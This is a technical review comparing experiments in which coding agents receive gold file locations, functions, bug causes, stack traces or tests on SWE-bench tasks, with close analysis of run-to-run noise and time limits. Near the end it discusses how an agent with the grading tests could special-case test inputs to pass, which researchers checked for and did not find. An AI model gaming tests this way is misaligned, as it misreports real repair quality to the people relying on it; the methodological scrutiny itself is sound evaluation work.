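Al Awad and Ivanov tested the effect of giving gold files to mini-SWE-agent, a small agent that works through shell commands. Three repair models each attempted the 500 Verified bugs under four conditions: with no hint, with files predicted by each of two small models (Qwen4B and Gemma4E4B), and with the gold files.

| Repair model | No hint | Qwen4B's files | Gemma4E4B's files | Gold files |
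|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 216 (43.2%) | 239 (47.8%) | 226 (45.2%) | 249 (49.8%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 187 (37.4%) | 206 (41.2%) | 218 (43.6%) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 267 (53.4%) | 289 (57.8%) | 293 (58.6%) | 304 (60.8%) |
| All three | 670 (44.7%) | 734 (48.9%) | 737 (49.1%) | 786 (52.4%) |

The agents could also work in other files. The experimenters could have enforced the location by blocking edits outside the gold files or by hiding the rest of the project, as Zhang and colleagues did with their core regions. Enforcement guarantees that the agent uses the location, but it rules out valid fixes in other files and may hide code that the agent needs to read. A hint avoids both problems, but the agent may ignore it. Al Awad and Ivanov don't report how often the agents edited the files they were given, so their results show the value of the hint and may understate the value of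 working in the right file.

These paired results compare gold files with no hint. Each model's wins and losses are estimated from the confidence intervals, but they add up to the totals in the paper.

| Repair model | Change in resolved rate | 95% interval | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | +6.6 points | 2.7 to 10.5 | 67 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | +9.2 points | 4.7 to 13.7 | 91 | 45 |
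| Qwen3.5-35B | +7.4 points | 3.4 to 11.4 | 72 | 35 |
| All three | +7.7 points | 5.3 to 10.1 | 230 | 114 |

The pooled interval is somewhat too narrow because it was calculated as if the 1,500 attempts were independent, though they cover the same 500 bugs. But the gain is clear for each model, so the conclusion doesn't depend on pooling.

### Why agents lost 114 repairs

With the gold files, the agents failed on 114 (17%) of the 670 bugs they had repaired without them. Each condition ran only once, and ordinary variation between runs is large enough to explain all 114 failures.

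In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, changing nothing between runs. One setup repaired 34.4% of the bugs in an average run. Over five attempts, it repaired 52.9% of the bugs at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Their results also give an estimate of how many repairs a plain rerun would lose. If an agent repairs a bug with probability p, the chance that it succeeds in one run and fails in the next is p(1 − p). Adding this up over all the bugs gives the expected number of losses. If the bugs vary independently, the same sum is the variance of the number of bugs repaired per run:

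expected losses = Σ p(1 − p) = (standard deviation of the number repaired)²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, or 7.5 bugs out of 500. Squaring 7.5 gives an estimate of about 56 repairs lost in a rerun, with about as many gained. Across their setups, the estimated losses range from 12 to 81. The losses with gold files average 38 per model, well within that range.

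The net gain of 116 repairs, however, is too large to be noise. A single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The three models gained between 6.6 and 9.2 points.

Other evidence suggests that the results of agent runs depend a lot on chance. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed repeated attempts by two older Llama models. Run-to-run differences accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and differences in issue difficulty accounted for 53%.

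A similar experiment on code that describes hardware circuits found almost no net gain. In *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the list of gold files for 511 bugs, and its repairs rose from 197 to 204. It repaired 120 bugs that it had failed to repair without the list, but failed on 113 that it had repaired without it. Two other agents gained about the same amount. Zou and colleagues argue that the list caused the losses because an agent treats it as an instruction to edit every file named, and so breaks files that it would otherwise have left alone. The list also omits how signals travel between the parts of a circuit, so the agent may repair a listed file and neglect the ones connected to it.

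The counts suggest another explanation. Given the gold files, Claude Code repaired 43% of the bugs it had repaired without them and 38% of the bugs it had failed to repair. Its first result barely predicted its second, which is strange because the bugs clearly varied in difficulty. Without hints, it had repaired 54% of those with the simplest fixes and 30% of those with the most complex. Either the agent was extremely inconsistent on these tasks, or something besides the file list differed between the runs. A second run without hints would help show which, and until there is one, the 113 losses are poor evidence that file hints make the agent worse at repair.

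### Hints from small models

In Al Awad and Ivanov's experiment, the gold files raised the pooled resolved rate by 7.7 points, and imperfect hints achieved more than half of that gain. Qwen4B's first choice was a gold file for about 62% of bugs, and its hints raised the rate by 4.3 points. For Gemma4E4B, the figures were about 64% and 4.5 points. If a correct hint helped as much as the gold files and a wrong one had no effect, the expected gain from Qwen4B's hints would be about 62% of 7.7, or 4.8 points.

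That account probably overstates how much the hints help. A small model mostly finds files that are easy to find, and the repair agent could often have found those itself. The evidence for each pairing is also weaker than the evidence for gold files. Four of the six comparisons have p-values below 0.05, but only one would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

A wrong hint can also do harm. When Tamoyan and colleagues gave agents the location and diagnosis of a different, randomly chosen bug, the resolved rate fell in nine of ten settings, by 5.5 points on average. These hints were less accurate than a slightly wrong location would be, because the diagnosis was wrong too.

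Agents that already search well seem to gain less from a predicted location. SHERLOC's own suggestions raised the resolved rate by 4.4 points on average, and by 8 to 12 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-Next-80B. But MiniMax-M2.5 lost 4 to 5 points. In SWE-agent, it already found the right file about as often as SHERLOC did, so the location could add little, and a bad diagnosis could still mislead it. Shi and colleagues tested newer models and other localizers, and found that predicted locations lowered the resolved rate in 17 of 18 settings, though mostly by small amounts.

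### Saving time under a 30-minute limit

Al Awad and Ivanov stopped each attempt after 30 minutes and counted it as a failure if the agent had not produced a valid patch. A hint can therefore turn a failure into a success just by saving time. An agent that needs 25 minutes to find a file and 10 minutes to fix it will fail unaided and succeed when given the gold file, even though it can do both steps. Unaided attempts averaged 11 minutes for Gemma 4 and over 15 minutes for the other two models, so some of these attempts probably ran out of time.

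Gold files shortened attempts by 154 seconds on average, counting only bugs with timings for both runs. The predicted files saved 101 and 52 seconds, even with the small models' search time included. For GLM-4.7, gold files saved 54 seconds in the paired comparison, but the average over all attempts rose slightly, from 919 to 948 seconds. Al Awad and Ivanov suggest that hints may help this model complete harder bugs on which it would otherwise fail or time out.

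Agents given the gold files did not consistently read less. GLM-4.7 read about 217,000 fewer tokens per bug, but Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each read about 50,000 more, an increase that could be chance. Gemma 4's attempts were still four minutes shorter in the paired comparison, so reading less can't explain the difference. It may have run fewer slow commands, or the server running the model may have been less busy.

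The paper doesn't report how many attempts timed out, so readers can't tell how much of the 7.7 points comes from bugs the agent couldn't locate and how much from bugs it couldn't finish in time. Repeating the experiment with a longer time limit would show the difference. The split also depends on the hardware, because an unaided agent on a faster server could search more in 30 minutes, and the hint would then help less.

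Saving effort doesn't always lead to more repairs. With SHERLOC's suggestions, Qwen3-Coder-480B in SWE-agent used 66% fewer tokens before its first edit, even counting the localizer's tokens, but its resolved rate stayed at 63.0%.

### Failures that remain with the gold files

Even with the gold files, Gemma 4 failed on 251 bugs, GLM-4.7 on 267 and Qwen3.5 on 196. Al Awad and Ivanov conclude that agents have a lot of room for improvement beyond localization, in writing patches, debugging and checking the result. The 714 failures show that knowing the file was often not enough for these models, but they are weaker evidence about what was missing.

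At least 114 of the failures were on bugs that the same model had repaired without a hint, so the model could both locate and fix them. Others may have come from the time limit or from defects in the benchmark. If the three models never passed any of Verified's 82 known defective tasks, those tasks would account for 246 of the failures, about a third.

Many of the remaining failures could be localization failures, because an agent given the gold file must still find the function and lines to change. In Sepidband and colleagues' pipeline experiment, failures where the pipeline chose the wrong function or other code element far outnumbered those where it chose the wrong file. An agent should make fewer of these errors than the pipeline because it can read the whole file and run tests, but it can still make them.

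Tamoyan and colleagues found signs of the same problem in agents. They looked at the 371 bugs for which SHERLOC had named exactly the right files. Agents resolved 82.5% of the bugs where SHERLOC's suggested line ranges covered every place the gold patch edited, and 59.9% of those where the ranges missed at least one place. The gap was at least 18.8 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and agent.

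Better line locations may not have caused all of that difference. A fix confined to one short passage is easier to locate in full and probably easier to write, and SHERLOC's diagnosis may also have been better for the bugs whose lines it located. To measure how much each kind of information contributes, an experiment would have to give agents the gold files for every bug, then add the gold functions and the bug's cause separately.

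## Gold files, gold functions and bug causes compared in one agent

Shi and colleagues gave one agent the gold files, the gold functions and a description of the bug's cause in separate runs, so what it gains from each can be compared. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent, the agent Al Awad and Ivanov also used. In every condition it could read and edit any file and run code. An attempt ended when it had cost $3 or taken 250 steps, where a step is one response from the model. The average attempt took about 12 steps, so few can have come near the step limit.

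The experiment covered four sets of tasks. The first two were the 500 Verified bugs with their original issues, and the same bugs with issues rewritten to remove clues about the location. The third was 480 tasks from SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images. The last was 221 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change 3.85 files on average, compared with 1.25 for Verified. These are the resolved rates:

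| Information supplied | Verified | Verified, clues removed | Multimodal | Pro bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| Gold files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Gold functions | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| Cause | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| Gold functions and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

The agent also used fewer tokens with every kind of hint. The savings below are relative to the unaided run on the same set:

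| Information supplied | Verified | Verified, clues removed | Multimodal | Pro bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold files | 17.4% | 35.9% | 16.8% | 11.3% |
| Gold functions | 26.7% | 39.2% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Cause | 24.3% | 27.7% | 15.0% | 3.8% |
| Gold functions and cause | 33.1% | 47.9% | 27.2% | 14.3% |

### Which gains are larger than chance

Each setting ran only once, and the 0.8-point gain from gold files on Verified amounts to four bugs. Shi and colleagues don't report how many individual bugs Luna gained and lost in this experiment, but another of their comparisons suggests how much its results vary. When Luna received locations predicted by a tool called LocAgent, it fixed 16 bugs that it had missed without them, and missed 23 that it had fixed. Even if chance caused all 39 changes, the difference between two runs with the same setup would have a standard deviation of about six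 bugs (√39), or 1.2 points. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested were noisier, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

A difference of four bugs could easily be chance by either estimate. The 14 bugs that gold functions added on Verified are about twice Luna's estimated standard deviation, but well within the range between two runs of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. The 33 bugs that functions and cause together added are too many to be chance by either estimate.

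The pattern across the four sets is more convincing than any single difference. The agent repaired more bugs with gold functions than with gold files on every set, though only 20 more in total. With the bug's cause, it repaired 8, 12 and 23 more bugs than with gold functions on three sets, and two fewer on Pro.

Naming the gold files added so little because Luna rarely needed the hint. In its unaided run on Verified, it opened at least one gold file in 99.0% of attempts, on average at step 1.6. That leaves only about five bugs for which the hint could name a file Luna would never have opened. For the rest, the hint could still save some reading, which probably explains why the token savings are so much clearer than the gains in repairs.

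### Whether the cause descriptions contained the fix

An agent wrote the cause descriptions after reading the bug report, the code before the fix, and the gold patch. It was told to explain why the failure occurred without saying where or how to fix it. Shi and colleagues don't report checking whether it complied.

Even a description that follows the rules can reveal much about the fix. For example, anyone told that Django's login method queries the database without a username can guess the remedy. A writer who has seen the gold patch can also reveal which of several reasonable behaviours the developers chose. That would help the agent pass tests whose requirements the issue never stated, without improving its diagnosis of the bug.

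The descriptions probably also revealed some of the location. On Verified, the cause alone saved nearly as many tokens as the gold functions did, which suggests that the agent had less searching to do. The cause did not make the location redundant, though, because adding the gold functions to it brought another 2.2 points with the original issues and 6.0 with the clues removed.

A comparison with SHERLOC suggests that the ban on fix instructions had some effect, and that Shi and colleagues' descriptions were much less than a full answer. Tamoyan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 diagnose each bug with the gold patch in view. Diagnoses in their setup normally include an idea for the fix. Given these diagnoses, MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-agent rose from 74.4% to 89.2%. Luna started from almost the same rate but reached only 80.0% with the functions and the cause. The comparison is loose because the models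 and agents differ.

Tamoyan and colleagues also tested which part of SHERLOC's own diagnoses helps. They kept its predicted locations fixed and varied the accompanying text. Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent repaired 44.7% of bugs unaided, 50.8% when the text explained the locations and the cause, and 51.2% when it gave only the idea for a fix. They conclude that the idea for a fix helps slightly more than the explanation, but a difference of two bugs is too small to support that. They also didn't test the locations without any text, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of a diagnosis from the value of a location.

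Diagnoses that were not derived from a gold patch give better evidence that causes matter. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) built FORECAST, a program that produces such diagnoses without a language model. It runs a bug's failing tests and some passing ones, and records details such as which conditions held and which values appeared. It then lists, in order of execution, up to ten points where the failing runs differed from the passing ones. The researchers added these lists to the issues in SWE-bench Lite and ran five repair systems with each of two models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the systems resolved 48.5% of the bugs without the lists and 70.9% with them. With Qwen3.5, the figures were 31.2% and 56.1%.

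When Smytzek and colleagues reduced each list to its files, functions and lines, mini-SWE-agent kept 9% of its gain and another agent, RepairAgent, kept 12%. This is weaker evidence about location than it appears, because only 55% of the lists named a gold file (one the developers changed) and 12% named a line inside the gold patch. For bugs whose lists named no gold file, the resolved rate still rose by 20.7 points with Haiku and 22.8 with Qwen3.5, nearly as much as for the other bugs. These agents gained from information about how the program failed even when it didn't point to the file that needed changing.

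FORECAST has its own unfair advantage because it reads the developers' hidden tests, which also decide whether a patch passes. This can't fully explain the gains, since RepairAgent could already run those tests and still gained 40 points or more with each model. But the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much a diagnosis would help when no failing test exists.

### Issues without location clues

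A bug report that names the faulty function makes the bug easier to locate. To measure how much this matters, Shi and colleagues had an agent rewrite every Verified issue. The agent read the original issue, the project's code and the gold patch, then removed direct clues to the bug's location while keeping the reported behaviour and the requirements for a repair.

Luna repaired 342 bugs from the rewritten issues, 25 fewer than from the originals, and used 35% more tokens. Gold files added 20 repairs with the rewritten issues, compared with 4 with the originals, and gold functions added 23, compared with 14. When given gold files, Luna's token use on the rewritten issues was within 5% of its use on the originals, so most of the extra tokens had been used to find the right file.

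The larger gains are less reliable than the token figures. Shi and colleagues calculate all of these gains from one unaided run on the rewritten issues, so an unusually poor result in that run would inflate every gain. They acknowledge that the rewriting may also have removed more than locations. When given the gold functions, Luna repaired 16 fewer bugs from the rewritten issues than from the originals, which suggests that the rewriting removed other useful information or that chance played a part. When also given the cause, Luna repaired 407 bugs from the rewritten issues and 400 from the originals.

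Removing file names alone has much less effect. Tamoyan and colleagues masked the file paths and project names in the Verified issues, and the average share of issues resolved across ten combinations of model and agent fell only from 53.3% to 52.8%. An agent can search for an error message or a function name instead, and its model may already have learned about the project in training. Qwen3-235B identified the right file 57.9% of the time with the paths masked and no access to the code or a list of files. In a similar test, its success ranged from 88% for the well-known Requests library to 33% for the less common pylint.

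In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this familiarity by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions consistently, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Resolved rates on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. More than 80% of the additional actions the agents took were to explore the code. Two of the models, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also appear in Shi and colleagues' study.

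To check whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to understand, Chen and colleagues applied it to bugs reported after the models' release. The agents again needed more actions, but their resolved rate didn't fall. So an unaided agent probably opens the right file almost immediately partly because it has seen these projects before, and on private code a gold location might add more than the 0.8 to 2.8 points in the Verified column.

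Real bug reports are often vague too. *Inquest* (2026), a paper on a tool for locating faults from issues and logs, found that 49% of the real reports in its benchmark named none of the files that the fix later changed. The rewritten issues may therefore be closer to some everyday reports than the originals are, although a real reporter wouldn't leave out every clue.

### Reports with images and fixes across many files

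On SWE-bench Multimodal, giving the agent the bug's cause added 32 repairs, while giving it the gold functions added nine. A picture of a wrongly drawn chart shows the symptom but may reveal little about the code behind it, and a written cause supplies some of that missing information. The agent still failed on 278 of the 480 tasks when it had both the functions and the cause.

On the Pro bugs, adding the cause to the gold functions did not increase repairs. Luna repaired 119 bugs with the functions alone and 117 with both. If outcomes changed between identical runs as often as they did on Verified, the difference in repairs between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about four bugs, and it is probably larger on Pro because the tasks are harder. The gains over the unaided run were four to eight bugs, so any of them could be noise, and a modest benefit from the cause could easily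 have gone undetected in a set this small.

Knowing the cause might also be expected to help less here because 82.8% of these fixes span more than one file, compared with 14.2% on Verified. A paragraph explaining why something fails doesn't identify every place the agent has to change. Giving the agent the cause saved only 3.8% of tokens, which fits this explanation, since the agent apparently still had to read nearly as much. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so no hint may be able to prevent some of the failures.

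### Locations predicted by six tools

Unlike gold locations, the locations a real localizer supplies are sometimes wrong. Shi and colleagues tested six localizers, three on Verified and three on the 854 Java bugs in Defects4J version 3.0.1, where the agent starts from a failing test instead of an issue. They gave each localizer's suspicious locations to mini-SWE-agent running Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and compared each of the 18 combinations with an unaided run.

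The change in resolved rate ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 points. The only gain was two bugs, for Gemini with a localizer called CoSIL. The largest loss was 38 bugs, for Gemini with SoapFL on Defects4J. No single difference is significant after correcting for 18 tests. The 17 losses out of 18 are not strong evidence of harm either, because each unaided run is the baseline for three comparisons, and one that did well by chance could make all three look like losses.

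Shi and colleagues also grouped the bugs by how well the localizer had done. Adding up their groups over all 18 comparisons gives this:

| Localizer's suggestions | Attempts | Repaired unaided | Repaired with suggestions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct | 7,673 | 74.5% | 74.2% | −23 |
| First correct suggestion lower in the list | 1,241 | 60.0% | 56.8% | −39 |
| No correct suggestion | 3,266 | 58.2% | 53.9% | −140 |

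Wrong suggestions account for most of the harm. Correct ones brought no benefit overall, partly because they were usually about code the agent would have found anyway. Without suggestions, the agents opened a gold file in 96.6% to 99.4% of attempts on Verified and 88.6% to 99.2% on Defects4J. Suggestions barely changed these shares, but the agents reached a gold file sooner in all 18 settings, by an average of 0.1 to 2.0 steps.

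Reaching the relevant code sooner saved tokens during the repair in 16 settings. But running the localizer also uses tokens, and the total rose in 13 settings. OrcaLoca cut Luna's repair tokens by 6.5% but raised the total by 130%. The savings from gold locations are therefore an upper limit that a real tool reaches only if its own search uses no tokens.

### Bugs that are easy to find are easier to fix

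The unaided column of the table is the best evidence so far that bugs that are harder to find also tend to be harder to fix. The agents received no suggestions in those runs, yet they repaired 74.5% of the bugs that a localizer ranked correctly and 58.2% of those it missed. The repair rate was higher for the correctly ranked bugs in all 18 comparisons. On Defects4J, for example, Luna unaided repaired 79.2% of the bugs for which AutoFL's first suggestion was correct and 63.0% of the bugs that AutoFL missed.

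Giving Luna the gold functions raised its overall repair rate on Verified by 2.8 points, less than ordinary runs alone would suggest. Unaided, Luna repaired 73.4% of all bugs and between 76.7% and 79.2% of those ranked correctly, depending on the localizer. Treating the higher figures as the repair rate under perfect localization would predict a gain of 3.3 to 5.8 points. Noise could explain the lower end of the gap between the predicted and measured gains, but an overestimate is what one would expect if the missed bugs were harder to repair as well as harder to find.

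### Recovering from wrong files

Agents usually follow hints about where to look. When they were given suggested files, between 86% and 100% of first inspections included one. Even when every suggested file was wrong, the agents started with one of them in most cases, and they then risk staying in the wrong file.

When agents began in a wrong suggested file, they often opened or edited a gold file later. The share of such attempts in which they did so ranged from 35% to 96% across the 18 settings and was above half in 13 of them. The repair model seems to affect this share more than the localizer does. The share was 67% to 91% for Luna and 35% to 67% for Gemini, and DeepSeek usually did at least as well as Luna. Agents that reached a gold file could still write a bad patch.

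Shi and colleagues read 40 attempts with entirely wrong suggestions to see how agents recovered. Some followed function calls until they reached the fault. In one bug from Mockito, a Java testing library, the agent traced the calls from the suggested code to the code that assigned the value. Others found evidence against the suggested explanation, or went back to the clues in the report and searched again.

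An agent with tools can therefore tolerate a bad location in a way that a fixed pipeline can't. These agents still repaired more than half of the bugs for which the localizer returned no correct location.

### More than one right place to edit

In 23 of those 40 attempts, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of the resulting patches passed the benchmark's tests. Many of the bugs could probably be fixed in more than one place, but the usual scoring counts these nine patches as localization errors.

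Shi and colleagues' comparison of successful patches for the same bug, written with and without suggestions, supports this. The patches edited different files in 11.6% of 1,095 cases on Verified and 9.9% of 1,851 cases on Defects4J. On Defects4J, they changed different lines in 44.7% of cases.

Not every difference is an alternative repair, since one patch may edit a file unnecessarily, and a patch can pass the tests without being correct. The comparison could also understate the variety of repairs, because it only pairs patches from the same model. But if even half of the differing files reflect real alternatives, a localizer that names a file outside the gold patch will sometimes be right but be scored as wrong.

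Gold patches can also include files that have nothing to do with the bug's cause because, as *Inquest* points out, developers often use a fix to tidy up or strengthen nearby files. An agent given these files has to work out which ones matter, and the developers' choice could lead it away from a simpler repair it would have made by itself. Gold-location experiments may therefore slightly understate how much an agent would gain from knowing every place where the bug can be fixed.

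### Why Al Awad and Ivanov found a larger gain

Gold files raised resolved rates by 6.6 to 9.2 points in Al Awad and Ivanov's experiment and by 0.8 points for Luna. Both experiments used mini-SWE-agent on the same 500 bugs and gave it the files as a hint it could ignore.

Chance can't explain much of the difference. If Luna's run with gold files was unlucky, the true gain might be 3 points, or 5 if its results vary as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. Al Awad and Ivanov's pooled interval starts at 5.3 points, and all three of their models gained. Smytzek and colleagues' repeated runs of a related Qwen3.5 model in the same agent also suggest that chance plays a small part. Two runs with the same setup had different outcomes on up to 73 of 300 bugs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for the difference between two runs on 500 bugs. Al Awad and Ivanov's Qwen3.5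 gained 7.4 points, more than three times that.

Model strength is a better candidate explanation. Al Awad and Ivanov's models repaired between 37.4% and 53.4% of the bugs unaided, so they had more failures left to fix than Luna did. That alone isn't enough, because the net gain from gold files was also a larger share of the unaided failures, at 12% to 16% for their models and 3% for Luna. For model strength to explain this, weaker models would also have to be worse at finding files, and Al Awad and Ivanov don't report how often their models opened a gold file without help.

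Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results give a rough estimate of how often Qwen3.5 would open a gold file unaided. Gemini repaired 57.8% of the Verified bugs without help, not far above Qwen3.5's 53.4%, and opened a gold file in 96.6% of attempts. If Qwen3.5 searched equally well, it would have failed to open a gold file for only about 17 bugs, but it repaired 37 more bugs with the hint. Some of the remaining gain could come from the agent trusting the right file sooner, or from not editing a wrong one that it had also opened.

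The other possible explanation is Al Awad and Ivanov's 30-minute limit, which gold files may have helped some attempts to meet. Luna had much looser limits of $3 and 250 steps and averaged only 12 steps, so saving a few steps could hardly turn a failure into a repair. The time limit would also explain why even small models' predictions helped Al Awad and Ivanov's agents by more than 4 points, while the predictions in Shi and colleagues' study mostly hurt slightly.

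Weak models and the time limit probably both contributed, since models that search slowly are also the most likely to run out of time. The published results don't show how much each contributed. Luna's results are the better guide for a strong agent with enough time and a familiar project, and there, knowing the right files gave almost no benefit.

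## Gold locations compared with gold tests, stack traces and API calls

An agent that knows where a bug is, and even why it happens, may still lack information it needs for the repair, such as exactly how the repaired code should behave, which existing functions to call, or how the program reaches the faulty code. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues extracted five kinds of information, which they call signals, from benchmark tasks and their gold patches. They gave an agent one signal at a time, so gold locations can be compared with other kinds of help.

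### The five signals

| Signal | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Edit location | The files, functions and line ranges that the gold patch changes, with the code around them |
| Execution context | A stack trace, which lists the chain of function calls that led to a failure, with about 15 lines of code for each call |
| API usage | Every function call that the gold patch adds or changes, with its arguments, its approximate line and usually the function's definition |
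| Reproduction test | The tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, with their code and a command to run them |
| Regression test | The names of the tests that already pass and must keep passing, with a command to run them |

Fixed rules extract all five signals, without a language model. The edit location comes directly from the gold patch, and the two kinds of test come from the benchmark's grading data. For API usage, the extraction program lists the calls in the gold patch and looks up each function. Several functions in a Python project can share a name, so the program runs the tests to see which definition each call reaches.

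The execution context takes more work to collect. Li and colleagues run the reproduction tests on the unrepaired code, and if that code crashes, the stack trace shows the calls that led to the crash. In most tasks, though, the code finishes normally and the test then finds a wrong result, so the stack trace doesn't include the faulty code. For those tasks, they instrument the gold locations and save the deepest call chain that reaches one.

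The researchers tested the signals with SWE-agent, which had a shell, a file editor and up to 120 steps per task. After removing tasks whose gold patch failed or whose reproduction tests would not run separately, they had 459 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench-Live (a newer benchmark of the same kind), and 220 Python and 211 Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They used GPT-5 on all four sets, GPT-4o on Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Live and the Python tasks from Pro. They ran the agent three times unaided and three times with each single signal, and averaged the results for each setup.

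The prompt described each signal as a colleague's work and instructed the agent to trust it fully, but some instructions were much stricter than others. An agent with the edit locations had to change every listed place and nothing else, and an agent with the API calls had to use all of them with exactly the same arguments. The prompt called the stack traces only "hints". Unlike Al Awad and Ivanov's hints, the strict wording makes clear that the list of locations is complete, but it also rules out valid repairs elsewhere. The comparison between signals therefore partly reflects how the prompt presented them.

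### What each signal added

Li and colleagues report these average resolved rates by type of task:

| Signal supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression tests | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit locations | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Reproduction tests | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

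About two-thirds of the tasks are bug fixes. On these, giving agents the gold locations removed a net 18% of the failures that occurred without help, and giving them reproduction tests removed 57%.

The table is better for comparing signals than for judging any one model. Li and colleagues don't say which models the averages cover, and the rates are lower than their other results suggest. The table's rate with execution context is about 36% when weighted by the number of tasks of each type, while their separate results for execution context average about 41% even with the weakest model on each benchmark.

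On Live and Pro, reproduction tests helped most. Execution context and API usage came next and helped about equally, followed by edit locations and then regression tests. On Verified, edit locations ranked second, roughly tied with execution context. Li and colleagues examined 50 Verified tasks to find out why API usage helped less there. Most of the calls were to Python's basic built-in functions, and most of the others were to popular libraries such as Django, SymPy and matplotlib, which the models probably knew from training.

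The gold location ranks fourth, but this understates its importance because the two signals ranked just above it, stack traces and API calls, usually include the location. In 962 of the 1,243 tasks (77%), the stack traces are recorded at the gold locations, so they lead to the place that needs editing. The API signal gives an approximate line for each call and also part of the fix. For one bug in Sphinx, it includes the call `result.append(addnodes.desc_sig_punctuation('', ', '))`, to go near line 112 of a named file. It would therefore be surprising if an agent with the API signal did worse than one with only the location.

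### Real and constructed stack traces

These are the resolved rates with execution context, split by whether the code really crashed or the researchers had to construct the trace with their recorder:

| Benchmark and model | Real crash | Constructed trace | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5 | 87.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Verified, GPT-4o | 42.1% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Live, GPT-5 | 64.0% | 39.9% | 45.0% |
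| Live, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 48.0% | 51.8% |
| Pro (Python), GPT-5 | 48.0% | 27.1% | 31.7% |
| Pro (Python), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0% | 35.3% | 40.0% |
| Pro (Go), GPT-5 | – | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Li and colleagues found that constructed traces helped about as much as edit locations, which is expected if these traces mainly show where to edit. They conclude that a real crash trace is far more informative because it shows the error and the exact point of failure.

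The first conclusion is plausible, but the two columns cover different bugs. Whether or not the agent is given a stack trace, a crash with a message such as "list index out of range" is probably easier to fix than a calculation that returns the wrong answer without an error. A fair comparison would use the gain over the unaided agent in each group, but the table has only the final rates.

### Locations combined with tests

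Li and colleagues also supplied the signals in pairs, to GPT-4o on Verified and to GPT-5 on the Python tasks from Pro. These are the pairs that include edit locations or reproduction tests:

| Other signal in the pair | Locations, Verified | Locations, Pro | Reproduction tests, Verified | Reproduction tests, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | 40.3% | 29.1% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Execution context | 44.0% | 34.1% | 64.9% | 79.1% |
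| API usage | 43.6% | 48.2% | 68.0% | 60.0% |

Locations and reproduction tests together gave 64.9% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro.

Regression tests add very little when combined with another signal. For example, adding them to the execution context raised the resolved rate by 0.4 points on Verified and 0.1 on Pro. The first row therefore reasonably approximates having only the locations or only the reproduction tests.

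On that basis, GPT-5 resolved about 29% of the Pro tasks when it knew where to edit, 57% when it had the tests, and 80% when it had both. Knowing the location added about 23 points when the agent already had the tests. It probably added much less without them. Scale Labs, which publishes SWE-bench Pro results, lists GPT-5 at 23.1% unaided on the public tasks, about 6 points below the rate with locations, though its setup and mix of programming languages differ. Li and colleagues suggest that the test results help the model work out how to change the places it has been shown.

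Giving GPT-4o the gold location as well as the gold tests raised its score on Verified by only 6 points. A failing test often leads an agent to the one file that a typical Verified fix changes, but the test may exercise only some of the code that a Pro fix has to change.

With all five signals, every tested combination of model and benchmark reached at least 97%, including GPT-4o on Verified. GPT-4o had the places to edit, the calls to insert with their arguments, and tests to run until they passed. Together these come close to the gold patch itself, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4o can write almost any patch.

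### Agents that could run the grading tests

The main objection to the ranking is that the reproduction tests are also the benchmark's grading tests. An agent that has them can run them, read the error and revise its patch until they pass. It then fails the task only if it has broken something else. No other signal lets the agent check its patch against the grading tests.

A model could exploit this by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected values. Li and colleagues inspected 50 patches by hand, had GPT-5 review the rest, and found no patch that cheated. That is good evidence against crude special-casing, but the tests could still give the model an advantage because they contain decisions the developers made.

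In one Django task, the tests create a database constraint with `violation_error_code="custom_code"` and require that it not equal a constraint without the custom code. An agent that reads these tests learns the parameter's exact name. It also learns that the equality check has to change, which a competent programmer could easily overlook. Using either fact isn't cheating, but an agent working from a bug report alone wouldn't have the tests.

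A patch can also pass the tests without being a good fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the automated grader's results with project maintainers' decisions on whether to accept the patches. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, after adjustment for how often they accepted the gold patches. The gap could plausibly be larger for an agent that works directly towards the tests, so the reproduction-test figures may overstate the gain in usable repairs.

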